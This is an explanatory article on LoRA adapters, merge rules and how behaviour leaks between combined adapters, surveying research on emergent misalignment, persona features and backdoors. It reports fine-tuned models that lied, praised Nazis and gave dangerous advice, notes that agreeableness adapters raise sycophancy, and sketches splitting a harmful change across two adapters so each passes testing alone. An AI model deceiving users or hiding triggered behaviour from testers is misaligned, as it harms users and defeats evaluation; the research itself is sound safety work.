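# Behaviour that leaks between adapters trained together or merged into one model

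## Adapters, merged models and what counts as leakage

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that a developer adds to a large language model to give it a skill, a style or a character. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, is called the base model. One base model can have many adapters. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) counted more than 2,300 published on the Hugging Face platform for a single version of Meta's Llama 2. Developers load several adapters at once, or merge their weights arithmetically into one model, because that costs far less than training a new model on all the adapters' training data.

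People who train adapters together or merge them into one model usually assume that each adapter's behaviour will stay separate, but this assumption can fail. *Leakage* occurs when a behaviour appears under a prompt, in an adapter or in a merged model that nobody trained it for. For example, a shop might merge an adapter that talks like a pirate, made for a children's game, with one that drafts invoices. If the invoices then open with "Ahoy", that is a mild case of leakage.

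### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model consists largely of matrix multiplications. The model represents each piece of text as a vector x, often several thousand numbers long, and a layer turns it into Wx, where W is a matrix of weights learned in the original training. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand customer letters with good replies. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so for each new task the developer must store and run another full-size copy of the model.

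Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a way around the copies. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and trains a separate weight update, ΔW, built from two thin matrices:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then A is r × k and B is d × r. The layer's output is the sum h = Wx + (α/r)BAx.

The update's rank, which is the number of independent directions in its matrix, is at most r. A maps the input vector to r numbers and B maps those numbers back to a full-length vector, so the update can respond to at most r features of the input and change the output in at most r directions. At rank 1, every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same row. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model to a task needs only a few such directions. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune the training when the rank changes.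 Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is initially zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model.

A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the full matrix (about 0.8%). The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 blocks, each with several matrices of this size. A developer who adapts two of them per block trains only 64 × 131,072 weights, about 8.4 million, or roughly 0.1% of the model.

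Hu and colleagues report that a full copy of GPT-3, a much larger model, takes 350 gigabytes and an adapter takes 35 megabytes. With adapters, a hundred customised versions take about 354 gigabytes, instead of 35,000 as full copies. Swapping versions also requires loading little data, because the machine replaces only A and B and keeps the large matrices in memory.

### Four ways of using several adapters

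The simplest arrangement is switching, with one adapter active at a time. Hugging Face's documentation page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* gives the command that activates the chosen adapter and keeps the others in memory, disabled. According to *MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026), large serving systems also typically send each request to exactly one adapter, even when they hold many.

Adding means that two or more adapters are active at once and the layer sums their contributions:

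h = Wx + ΔW1x + ΔW2x

Each adapter acts at full strength. A developer who wants a blend can interpolate instead, and Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, write the combined update as:

ΔW(λ) = (1−λ)ΔW1 + λΔW2

The mixing weight λ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the second adapter's share of the blend. At λ = 0.25, the first adapter keeps three quarters of its strength and the second contributes a quarter. At λ = 0.5, both run at half strength, so an equal blend is weaker than a plain sum. Dhasade and colleagues instead attach λ to the first adapter, so 0.3 in their formula corresponds to 0.7 in Zhou and Rodolà's.

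To merge adapters into the base weights, the developer computes W + ΔW1 + ΔW2 once and saves the result as an ordinary model, which runs without separate adapters. For a plain sum, this gives the same outputs as adding the adapters' outputs at run time, apart from rounding, because multiplying x by the summed matrix equals summing the separate products. However, the adapters can no longer be switched off. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the original W, but someone who downloads only the merged model does not have BA.

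A detail of the arithmetic matters here. Some software sums the A matrices and the B matrices separately and multiplies afterwards. Leaving the weights aside, that gives

(B1 + B2)(A1 + A2) = B1A1 + B2A2 + B1A2 + B2A1

and the last two terms belong to neither adapter. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, advise against the shortcut and recommend working with the full product (α/r)BA. The blog post Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* lists both kinds of option for its adapter library. The one named "linear" sums A and B separately, while "cat" stacks the matrices, so that the result behaves as if both adapters were active with their chosen weights. Two developers can therefore each report a "linear merge" of the same adapters and have different models.

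Routing selects adapters according to the input. Dhasade and colleagues' system converts a query into an embedding (a vector that captures what kind of text it is) and retrieves the adapters for the known tasks whose stored embeddings are closest. It then computes h = Wx + Σ wᵢΔWᵢx, where the weights wᵢ sum to 1 and are larger for closer tasks. In Shah and Wagle's system, a small network scores the adapters for every token, the word fragment that a model reads and writes, so one adapter can handle the code in an answer and another the mathematics. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) selects adapters separately for each adapted matrix. With routing, the combination changes from one query to the next, and a pool of 2,300 adapters allows more than 2.6 million pairs.

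### Rules for merging

Plain sums and interpolations are the most basic merge rules, and three others recur throughout the research.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get a task vector, which for a LoRA adapter is ΔW. Adding several task vectors to the base model, multiplied by a scaling factor, combines the tasks, and subtracting one weakens the model's performance on the task it came from.

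*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) presents TIES, a method meant to keep the updates from cancelling one another. It first resets all but the largest changes in each update to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign, plus or minus, that has the greater total size across the updates. The merged value is the average of the remaining changes with that sign.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presented DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE deletes a randomly chosen share p of the changes in each update and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps the layer's expected output the same. The developer then combines the resulting updates by another rule, such as task arithmetic or TIES.

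Hugging Face's developer guide *Model merging* describes the aim of merging as combining the abilities of several models in one, without additional training. Researchers have also mostly measured abilities. Zhou and Rodolà observe that work on merge rules scores them on the tasks the adapters were trained for, although the rules also differ in how much of an untrained, unwanted trait they leave in place.

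### Describing what leaks

A *trained behaviour* is behaviour that the training examples directly taught, measured on the same kind of prompt. If a firm trains an adapter on its past replies to complaints, and the adapter answers new complaints in the same style, that style is the trained behaviour.

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts after training on a narrow set of harmful or wrong answers. If an adapter is trained only on bad medical advice, a dangerous answer to a question about headaches is trained behaviour. If the model suggests something reckless to a user who mentions being bored, the misalignment is emergent, because no training example dealt with boredom. Zhou and Rodolà distinguish the two with paired sets of questions, in which a general question about being bored is matched with a version that takes place in a hospital. Only the subject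 area differs, so the two scores are comparable.

A *persona* is a consistent character that a model adopts, such as ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting. The default persona is the one the model shows without special instructions. Developers often set a persona through a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions that come before the user's message and fix the model's role or style. According to Gizmodo, the Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

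A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A shopping assistant might compare products fairly but praise one brand whenever a message contains a certain nonsense word. Testers who do not know the word would be unlikely to see this. An attacker can plant a backdoor, but careless training can also create one. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes traits that seemed to be gone but came back under prompts resembling the one used in training.

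*Retention* is the share of a behaviour's original strength that is left after merging. If an adapter ends 80% of its replies with a company slogan, the base model never does so, and the merged model does so in 20% of replies, retention is 25%. Where the base model already scores above zero, Zhou and Rodolà subtract that score first:

retention = (merged score − base score) / (adapter's score − base score)

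Correcting for guessing can make a large difference. On a yes-or-no test where guessing gives 50%, a fall from 90% to 60% leaves two thirds of the raw score but only a quarter of the adapter's gain over guessing.

The term leakage covers both wanted and unwanted spread. Developers want an adapter that learned politeness from English letters to be polite in French too, and Riché and colleagues describe the task as *selective generalization*, which means spreading the wanted trait without the unwanted one. Leakage also differs from what the merging literature calls interference, where a merged model does worse at a task than the adapter made for it. A merged model can show both at once, for example by writing less accurate invoices in pirate speech.

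### Why leakage needs a route

Training one LoRA adapter cannot alter a separately stored sibling, meaning another adapter made for the same base model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the base model is frozen during LoRA training, so only the adapter's own weights change. Suppose a developer has stored adapter 2 in a file and now trains adapter 1 over the same base. Training changes A1 and B1 but leaves W, A2 and B2 as they were. W + ΔW2 is therefore the same matrix, and adapter 2, run alone, computes exactly what it did before.

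This follows from the arithmetic, but only if the base stays fixed. If a developer merges adapter 1 into W and then loads adapter 2, adapter 2 runs on a changed base. Hugging Face's software can also train whole layers, such as the output layer, alongside an adapter. Unless those layers are used only with that adapter, the other adapters will run on weights they were not trained with.

When the base model is fixed, a behaviour can spread in four ways: different prompts share weights, adapters are active together in training, one adapter's outputs are used as another's training data, or updates are summed in one model.

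A model with one adapter, or none, uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on an example under one persona changes the weights that all the other personas use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes deployed models that began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The habit was especially common under the Nerdy setting and then spread beyond it.

When two adapters are active together in training, the training signal depends on their joint output, so each tends to learn less of what the other already supplies. Riché and colleagues use this on purpose. They first train an adapter only on an unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a new adapter learns a task from data that contain the same trait. They discard the frozen adapter at deployment. This is a form of *inoculation*, which means supplying an unwanted trait from outside during training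 so that the weights being trained learn less of it. The frozen adapter does not change, which agrees with the rule about stored siblings, but its presence during training changes what the new adapter learns.

A behaviour can also pass from one adapter to another when a developer trains the second on text generated by the first. Reading the text is not always enough to notice this. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the examples that passed a trait from one model to another contained only sequences of numbers.

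Summing two adapters' updates in one model requires no further training. Both adapter files remain intact, and each adapter on its own still behaves as it did when tested. But the merged model runs on W + ΔW1 + ΔW2, or on the combination produced by a rule such as TIES, and neither adapter was tested with those weights. A router that blends several adapters also creates an untested combination, but only for a single query.

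## Why adapters affect one another when they are combined

When two adapters are active in the same layer, both act on every input that reaches it. The more strongly one adapter responds to inputs it was not made for, the more it interferes with the other. Even adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, can interfere in this way.

### What an adapter adds to the wrong input

A rank-1 update has the form ΔW1 = b1a1ᵀ, where a1 and b1 are vectors and b1 includes the scaling constant. For an input x, the update adds

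ΔW1x = b1(a1·x)

The dot product a1·x measures how far x points along a1 and sets the strength of the adapter's response, so a1 is called the reading direction. The vector b1 is called the writing direction because the adapter changes the layer's output along it.

Now add a second adapter, ΔW2 = b2a2ᵀ, and take an input x2 of the kind that adapter 2 was made for:

h = Wx2 + b2(a2·x2) + b1(a1·x2)

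The last term is adapter 1's contribution to an unrelated task. It is zero only if a1·x2 = 0, that is, when adapter 1's reading direction is orthogonal (at right angles) to the input. An interpolated merge multiplies the term by 1−λ, which makes it smaller but not zero.

Suppose the inputs to the pirate and invoice adapters have only three features: game dialogue, billing, and a request to write something. A request for game dialogue is x1 = (1, 0, 1) and a request for an invoice is x2 = (0, 1, 1). If the pirate adapter has a1 = (1, 0, 1), then a1·x1 = 2 and a1·x2 = 1, so it responds half as strongly to the invoice request as to the game dialogue request. With a1 = (1, 0, 0), it would respond only to the game dialogue request.

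Training on pirate dialogue alone does not favour the second version. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes a1 by a multiple of the current input, because the loss depends on a1 only through a1·x. Features that all the examples share therefore enter the reading direction along with the distinctive ones. Correcting this would require an invoice among the training examples.

Behaviour can leak between adapters even when their reading directions are orthogonal. Suppose adapter 1 reads along a1 = (1, 0), adapter 2 reads along a2 = (0, 1), and an input meant for adapter 2 is x2 = (1, 1). Both dot products equal 1, so both adapters respond fully. Leakage from adapter 1 depends on the angle between a1 and the inputs that adapter 2 will receive, and real inputs contain much besides the feature that adapter 2 uses.

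Summing the A and B matrices separately, as a shortcut, also lets adapters affect one another. It adds two terms, one of which is b1(a2·x2), up to a constant. Because of this term, adapter 2's own inputs produce adapter 1's change in the output, even when a1·x2 is zero.

### Why similarity scores for updates can mislead

A common way to compare two updates is to take their inner product, which means multiplying the matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the sizes of the two updates gives their cosine similarity, between −1 and 1. For rank-1 updates the inner product splits into two factors:

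⟨ΔW1, ΔW2⟩ = (b1·b2)(a1·a2)

If either factor is zero, the whole product is zero. Let both adapters have the reading direction (1, 0), and let b1 = (1, 0) and b2 = (0, 1). The updates are

ΔW1 = [1 0; 0 0] and ΔW2 = [0 0; 1 0]

with a semicolon between rows. No entry is nonzero in both matrices, so the inner product is 0 and the updates look unrelated. Yet for x = (1, 0) each adapter responds at full strength, and together they change the output by (1, 1). Neither cancels the other, but someone who wanted only adapter 2's effect gets both.

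Cosine similarity can also mislead when adapters start from different random values. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished working draft, describes adapters for 134 personality traits on the model Qwen3.5-4B. For 40 of the traits, the researchers trained a second adapter on the same data from a different random start. The two versions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.018, although they had learned the same trait. The draft attributes this to the random start: two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 2,560-dimensional space overlap by about 64/2,560, or 0.025. Among adapters with the same start, similarities were informative, and the pattern of which traits resembled which was nearly identical in both runs (a correlation of 0.997).

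A low cosine similarity between adapters from two unrelated developers is therefore weak evidence that they won't interfere with each other. A more direct check is to run adapter 2's inputs through adapter 1 and measure the size of ΔW1x2. Interference also depends on b1 and b2, the directions in which the adapters write. When these point the same way, the adapters' contributions reinforce each other, which is a particular worry if adapters trained on different harmful data share a direction for misalignment.

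### A bound on leakage, and its price

Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, proved a limit on this kind of leakage in a simplified setting. Their model is a linear classifier, a single matrix that turns an input vector into one score per class and picks the highest. All inputs have length 1. The number ε₂ is an upper limit on the size of the dot product between any two inputs from different tasks, and ε₁ is the limit for two different inputs from the same task. If x belongs to another task, adapter i changes the score of any class k by at most

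|(ΔWᵢx)ₖ| ≤ Cε₂

Adapters affect one another because of how their reading directions form. Xu and colleagues train with a penalty on large weights and show that, in the exactly orthogonal case, every row of the best adapter is a weighted sum of that adapter's training inputs. The adapter's response to a foreign input is then a weighted sum of the dot products between that input and the training inputs. With nearly orthogonal data, each dot product is at most ε₂, and a similar argument holds. If inputs from different tasks are exactly orthogonal, nothing leaks. Otherwise the constant C matters, and in the proof it includes the square root of the number of training examples.

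A second bound in the same proof implies that the inner product of two updates is also small when ε₂ is small. However, a small inner product does not guarantee a small ε₂, as the two matrices above show.

These assumptions are hard to meet. Because ε₂ must cover every pair of inputs, one invoice that resembles one line of game dialogue raises it. The theory also requires (N−1)ε₁ < 1 for N training examples, so with 1,001 examples, ε₁ must be below 0.001. Exact orthogonality is even harder to achieve, because a 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal inputs, including those that represent the pretraining data.

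Xu and colleagues call near-orthogonality "arguably a strong assumption", and they measured the similarity of real features in four image models. Features of photographs from different classes had an average cosine similarity of about −0.002, with standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.07, while those from the same class averaged 0.23 to 0.27. The averages across classes fit the theory well, but the bound depends on the least orthogonal pair.

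According to the same theory, merging reduces the normalised margin even when the adapters are perfectly orthogonal. This margin is the smallest gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, divided by the overall size of the weight matrix, so it indicates how large a disturbance the classifier tolerates. If the base model and each of T adapters have a margin of γ on their own data, the best possible merge has a margin of γ/√(T+1) across all the data. Three adapters halve the margin and eight reduce it to a third. These guarantees cover only the training examples, and Xu and colleagues leave performance on new inputs to further work.

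They turned the theory into a merge rule called MaLoRA, which gives more weight to adapters that separate their classes less confidently, and tried it on ordinary nonlinear networks. Across six benchmarks, MaLoRA's merged models kept 93.3% of the single adapters' accuracy on average, against 92.9% for plain averaging. But every merge rule kept only 64% to 66% on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. The same rules all kept more than 96% on PACS, which mixes photographs, cartoons and sketches, even though its features departed further from orthogonality within classes than Terra Incognita's did. A developer could not have predicted from the average feature correlations which merge would fail. These scores measure only interference with the trained tasks, not leakage.

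### A shared input in image models

The leakage term has visible effects in image generators. Users train a small adapter on three to five pictures of, for example, their cat, and tie it to a rare word such as "xlo" that then stands for that cat in prompts. In *TARA*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined images generated with two such adapters active at once. In some, an object appeared but lost its distinctive look. In others, features from one adapter's training pictures turned up on the other adapter's object. In a picture of a dog with glasses, for example, the dog took on colour from the background of the glasses adapter's training pictures.

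Peng and colleagues measured how strongly each adapter changed the model's processing of each word in the prompt. Most of the effect fell on the marker that opens every prompt, although they had expected it to fall on the adapter's own rare word. This does no harm with one adapter, but with two, the model receives Δ1x + Δ2x at the same position, where x is the marker's vector and is common to both. Each adapter had learned to respond to something that is always present, which is the third feature of the invoice example.

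Their remedy, applied in one kind of layer, sets an adapter's output to zero for everything except its own rare word. In an example with a cat in a bowl, both objects then kept their identity, but the cat's body still took on some of the bowl's colour because the adapters' effects mixed again later in the model. Peng and colleagues attribute this remaining leakage to attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the image each word influences. The rare words influenced regions all over the picture, including the other object. An additional training objective tied each rare word to the region of its ordinary noun ("cat", "bowl"), and with both changes the example image came out right.

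### When two harmless shifts cross a threshold

So far the adapters' contributions have simply added up. In a real network, nonlinear functions follow the matrix multiplications, so the adapters' combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose a unit in the network switches on when its input exceeds 1, and the base model gives it an input of 0. Two adapters each add 0.6. Either one alone leaves the unit off, but together they raise the input to 1.2 and switch it on. Tests of either adapter alone would show no change, so an attacker could split a harmful change between two adapters. The result also depends on the merge rule. An equal interpolation halves both shifts, so the total is 0.6 and the unit stays off.

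Depth creates interactions even without a threshold. If adapter 1 acts in an early layer, its output becomes part of the input to later layers, where adapter 2 acts. Suppose the input passes on unchanged except for what the adapters add. The combined change then includes the term

b2(a2·b1)(a1·x)

which is large when adapter 1 writes in the direction that adapter 2 reads. Adapter 2 might ignore x completely when used alone, with a2·x = 0, and still respond once adapter 1 has altered the signal.

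To measure interaction, a tester needs the same behaviour score under four conditions: neither adapter (f₀), each one alone (f₁ and f₂), and both (f₁₂). The second-order difference is

I = f₁₂ − f₁ − f₂ + f₀

It is zero when the two effects add up exactly, positive when the combination does more than that, and negative when it does less. Some invented scores show how it behaves:

| Case | Neither | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Both | I |
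|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | −0.40 |
| Rare behaviour | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

A negative value does not necessarily mean that the adapters work against each other. It can arise in the ceiling case because a rate cannot exceed 1. For the rare behaviour, the interaction appears clear when rates are added but small when odds are multiplied. Each adapter alone multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 5.2, from 1 in 99 to 1 in 19. If the two multiplied the odds independently, the combined rate would be about 21%, close to the 20% in the table. A claim that adapters do or do not combine additively therefore needs to state what was measured and on which scale.

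Behaviour can leak even when I is zero. For example, I is zero if the pirate adapter makes invoices 30% more piratical whether or not the invoice adapter is present.

### How nearly adapters add up

The best evidence for additive behaviour comes from personality adapters. *Persona Cartography* (2026) describes adapters that strengthen or weaken one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The experiments covered six models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Scaling up an adapter shifted its trait fairly steadily, and combining several adapters produced mixed personas "approximately additively". Scores on ability tests held up at moderate strengths.

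Such adapters combine predictably, but they also affect behaviour beyond the intended trait. In the same experiments, changes in neuroticism affected how frustrated a model became, and changes in agreeableness affected sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. If the effects of adapters add up, a developer who includes an agreeableness adapter for a friendlier tone should also expect some sycophancy.

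*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* reports much larger departures from additivity. Its researchers built five trait directions from their adapters, applied ten mixtures of them to Qwen3.5-4B, and had another model score the replies. The median deviation from the additive prediction was 53% of the prediction, about two and a half times what noise in the scoring would explain. Pushing any one trait down also lowered both conscientiousness and intellect. Combining an adapter with a system prompt for the same trait also had less effect than the sum of the two. If the shift in the model's internal activity from the prompt alone is set to 1.00, the adapter alone shifted it by 0.70 and both together by 1.18, instead of 1.70.

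The draft deserves less weight than the study of six models because it covers one small model, 24 scenarios and ten mixtures. The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Many readers would call a mixture roughly additive if every trait moves in the expected direction, even when the size of each change differs from the prediction by half. That accuracy may be enough for setting a chatbot's tone, but it is too low to support a claim that a harmful tendency stays below some limit.

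Work on adapter selection gives less reason to worry about direct conflict. In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) trained 260 adapters on different language tasks for each of three base models. For every query, their system, LoGo, attaches all the adapters for a single pass and scores how strongly each responds. One version of the score is the length of ΔWx, which for a rank-1 adapter is the length of b times the absolute value of a·x. LoGo keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and weights them by score.

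Lee and colleagues then compared the outputs of the adapters that LoGo had selected together. About 16% of the pairs had a negative cosine similarity, meaning that their outputs pointed partly in opposite directions. They concluded from this and from stable test scores that destructive interference was "not a dominant effect" under their method. Comparing outputs on real queries avoids the problem with comparing weights, but a negative cosine identifies only pairs whose outputs oppose each other. A pirate accent could leak into an invoice without the two adapters' outputs opposing each other, so such a pair could easily be among the other 84%.

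Lee and colleagues also attribute the low conflict partly to choosing adapters anew for each query. In a fixed merge, each adapter keeps its weight even on queries where it is irrelevant. When the researchers gave 20 adapters equal weights on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, average scores were lower than LoGo's in all five task groups. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, equal weighting scored 33.0, slightly below the base model's 34.0, while LoGo scored 35.9.

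An adapter can lower a model's score outside its own subject even when it is used alone. The base model solved 3.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% when a medical adapter was added and 1.4% with a creative-writing adapter. In the other four tests of a single adapter on a subject it wasn't trained for, scores were level with the base model's or slightly higher. A drop in a merged model's score is therefore not in itself evidence that its adapters interact.

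### Reasoning traces in a merged medical model

Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, reports a case in which merging seems to undo a restraint. The base model was Qwen3-14B, which can write out its reasoning between special tags before it answers. Zou trained one adapter on medical text, to add knowledge, and another on instructions paired with suitable answers. Both datasets came from MedicalGPT, a public collection. Zou then interpolated between the two adapters, raising the medical-text adapter's mixing weight, α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

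Zou tested the models with several system prompts. The strictest prohibited reasoning and reasoning tags and allowed only the final answer. As the medical-text adapter's share grew, the model began writing reasoning traces again despite the ban. Zou interprets this as a conflict inside the model, in which the instruction adapter suppresses a habit from pretraining and the medical-text adapter brings it back.

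Zou measures leakage by searching for markers, such as the tags or the phrases "Step 1:" and "let's think". This detects the form of a reply but does not show whether the model reasoned. Zou also warns that MedicalGPT may itself contain reasoning traces. If it does, an adapter could have learned them directly, and they would be trained behaviour rather than earlier behaviour returning. The main experiment used a single random seed. Zou reports that a second set of adapters showed the same trend but gives no figures for it.

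Zou's main result is a reported increase of 3 to 15 times in reasoning traces "when domain-adapted and instruction-tuned adapters are merged". Zou calculates this ratio at α = 1.0, where the instruction adapter has a weight of zero. The ratio therefore compares the medical-text adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, and does not show what happens when the two are combined.

Zou also states that the increase holds across eight model families. But elsewhere the paper describes the eight-family comparison as a study of models without fine-tuning, and its full results list models, prompts and sampling settings but no merge ratios. Those results do show that a prompt's wording can greatly change how often markers appear. Qwen3-8B, with no adapter, produced markers in 1% to 2% of replies when the system prompt mildly asked it not to show its reasoning. Under the strict prompt the rate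 was 64% to 72%, perhaps because that prompt names the tag it forbids.

Dilution could be a simpler explanation for the traces in the merged model. Interpolation weakens the instruction adapter as it strengthens the other one, so at α = 0.8 the instruction adapter's restraint on the habit has a fifth of its original strength. If the habit was always present in the base model, this weakening alone could bring it back, and quite suddenly if a threshold is involved. To separate dilution from interaction, a tester would need the four conditions of the second-order difference: neither adapter, each adapter alone, and both together at full strength. Interpolation never produces the last condition because it strengthens one adapter only by weakening the other.

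Zou then looked for where in the network the conflict arises. Zou compared a model's internal activity under a plain prompt with its activity under the strict prompt, using centred kernel alignment, which scores similarity up to a maximum of 1. The score stayed above 0.98 in the early layers and dropped in the last six to ten. A single direction accounted for much of the difference in those later layers, and simple classifiers trained on their activity were better at predicting whether a reply would contain traces.

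These measurements compare two prompts, so they show where an instruction has its effect, not where two adapters interfere with each other. One would also expect replies that open with different words to differ in the late layers. Zou did compare the two updates directly. The medical-text update was larger in every layer, and the cosine similarity between the two was generally small but rose towards the later layers. As the rank-1 example showed, we can't tell from a small similarity whether both adapters respond to the same inputs.

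The intervention acts on the model's final scores for each possible next token. If z is the list of scores and u is a direction of length 1 associated with reasoning traces, the adjusted scores are

z′ = z − γ(u·z)u

At γ = 1 this removes the component along u. Higher values reverse it, so at γ = 5, the highest value Zou tried, the component points the opposite way at four times its original size. In a version of Llama 8B trained to reason like DeepSeek's R1 model, stronger suppression cut violations of the strict prompt from over 80% to under 35%. Two models without such training changed much less. This is good evidence that the direction influences whether a model writes traces. But none of these models had merged adapters, so the test does not establish that merging brings traces back through the same direction.

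Zou applied the idea to the merge itself only in a small trial. In each layer, Zou took the difference between the two updates as the direction of conflict, removed that component from the instruction update, and then merged. This could improve accuracy or reduce the traces compared with removing a random direction, but Zou presents it only as a proof of concept.

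## How training on one task changes behaviour on unrelated prompts

A single adapter can leak with no sibling present, because all prompts share its weights. Most research on this route concerns emergent misalignment.

### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training models to write insecure code changed their behaviour on unrelated prompts. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not warn the user. The fine-tuned models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

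The experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, called "educational", kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The educational result shows that the insecure code alone cannot explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intent matters, because an assistant seems malicious when it hides flaws from an unsuspecting user but not when it helps a teacher.

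To measure misalignment, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. On eight selected questions, 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks, the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

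### The same effect in small adapters

Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports instead of code. They produced emergent misalignment with LoRA adapters, including in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Some of the adapters had rank 1, so a broad change in behaviour does not require a complicated update.

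Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained rank-32 adapters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On the eight standard questions, the trained models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Models with adapters trained on good advice in the same fields gave such answers at most 0.5% of the time.

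### Why a general trait can be easier to learn than a narrow rule

According to the leading explanation, a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains and cheats, because it has to predict text by many kinds of author. Later training refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant.

When a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice, the update could fit the examples with a narrow rule, such as giving bad advice only about medicine. It could also strengthen a trait the model already represents, such as malice or recklessness. A small change to that trait makes every bad answer in the data more likely. It also makes the model behave harmfully on all kinds of prompt, and the data contain no good advice on other subjects to correct this.

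An example with invented numbers shows why gradient descent would favour the trait. Suppose a small step along the trait's direction improves the fit five times as fast as an equal step along a narrow medical direction. Gradient descent moves in proportion to these slopes, so it also moves five times as far along the trait's direction. The trait's direction then contributes 5 × 5 = 25 times as much improvement as the medical one, or about 96% of the total. Dubiński and colleagues cite evidence from Soligo and colleagues (2026) that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct directions inside real models, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default.

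Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such traits inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction and only occasionally active. They compared 2.1 million features before and after training on bad advice and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it writes, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

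The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature therefore has a causal effect on misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad advice. Each reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the result suggests that training can easily produce general misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it. The model referred to a "bad boy" persona in some of its reasoning traces.

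Vetter and colleagues repeated the steering in their four models. About a fifth of the features they had selected by meaning could induce misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised misalignment to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect. Subtracting a feature in a misaligned model could reduce misalignment to about 1%, but the features that induced misalignment best did not always suppress it best. A feature that can produce a behaviour may therefore not be the one responsible for it after fine-tuning.

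### Evidence that the persona exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf searched for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with no adapter loaded. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because only the system prompt changed, the difference in internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four subject areas and reduced the differences in each to a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

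Removing the subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace's direction to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These results fit the leading explanation well, but removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment does not show that a developer can teach a model the narrow task without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

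Editing the weights after training did not remove the misalignment. Nadaf also found that separately trained misaligned adapters shared an internal direction, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for the comparison. Harmful adapters trained on unrelated subjects may therefore reinforce one another when merged.

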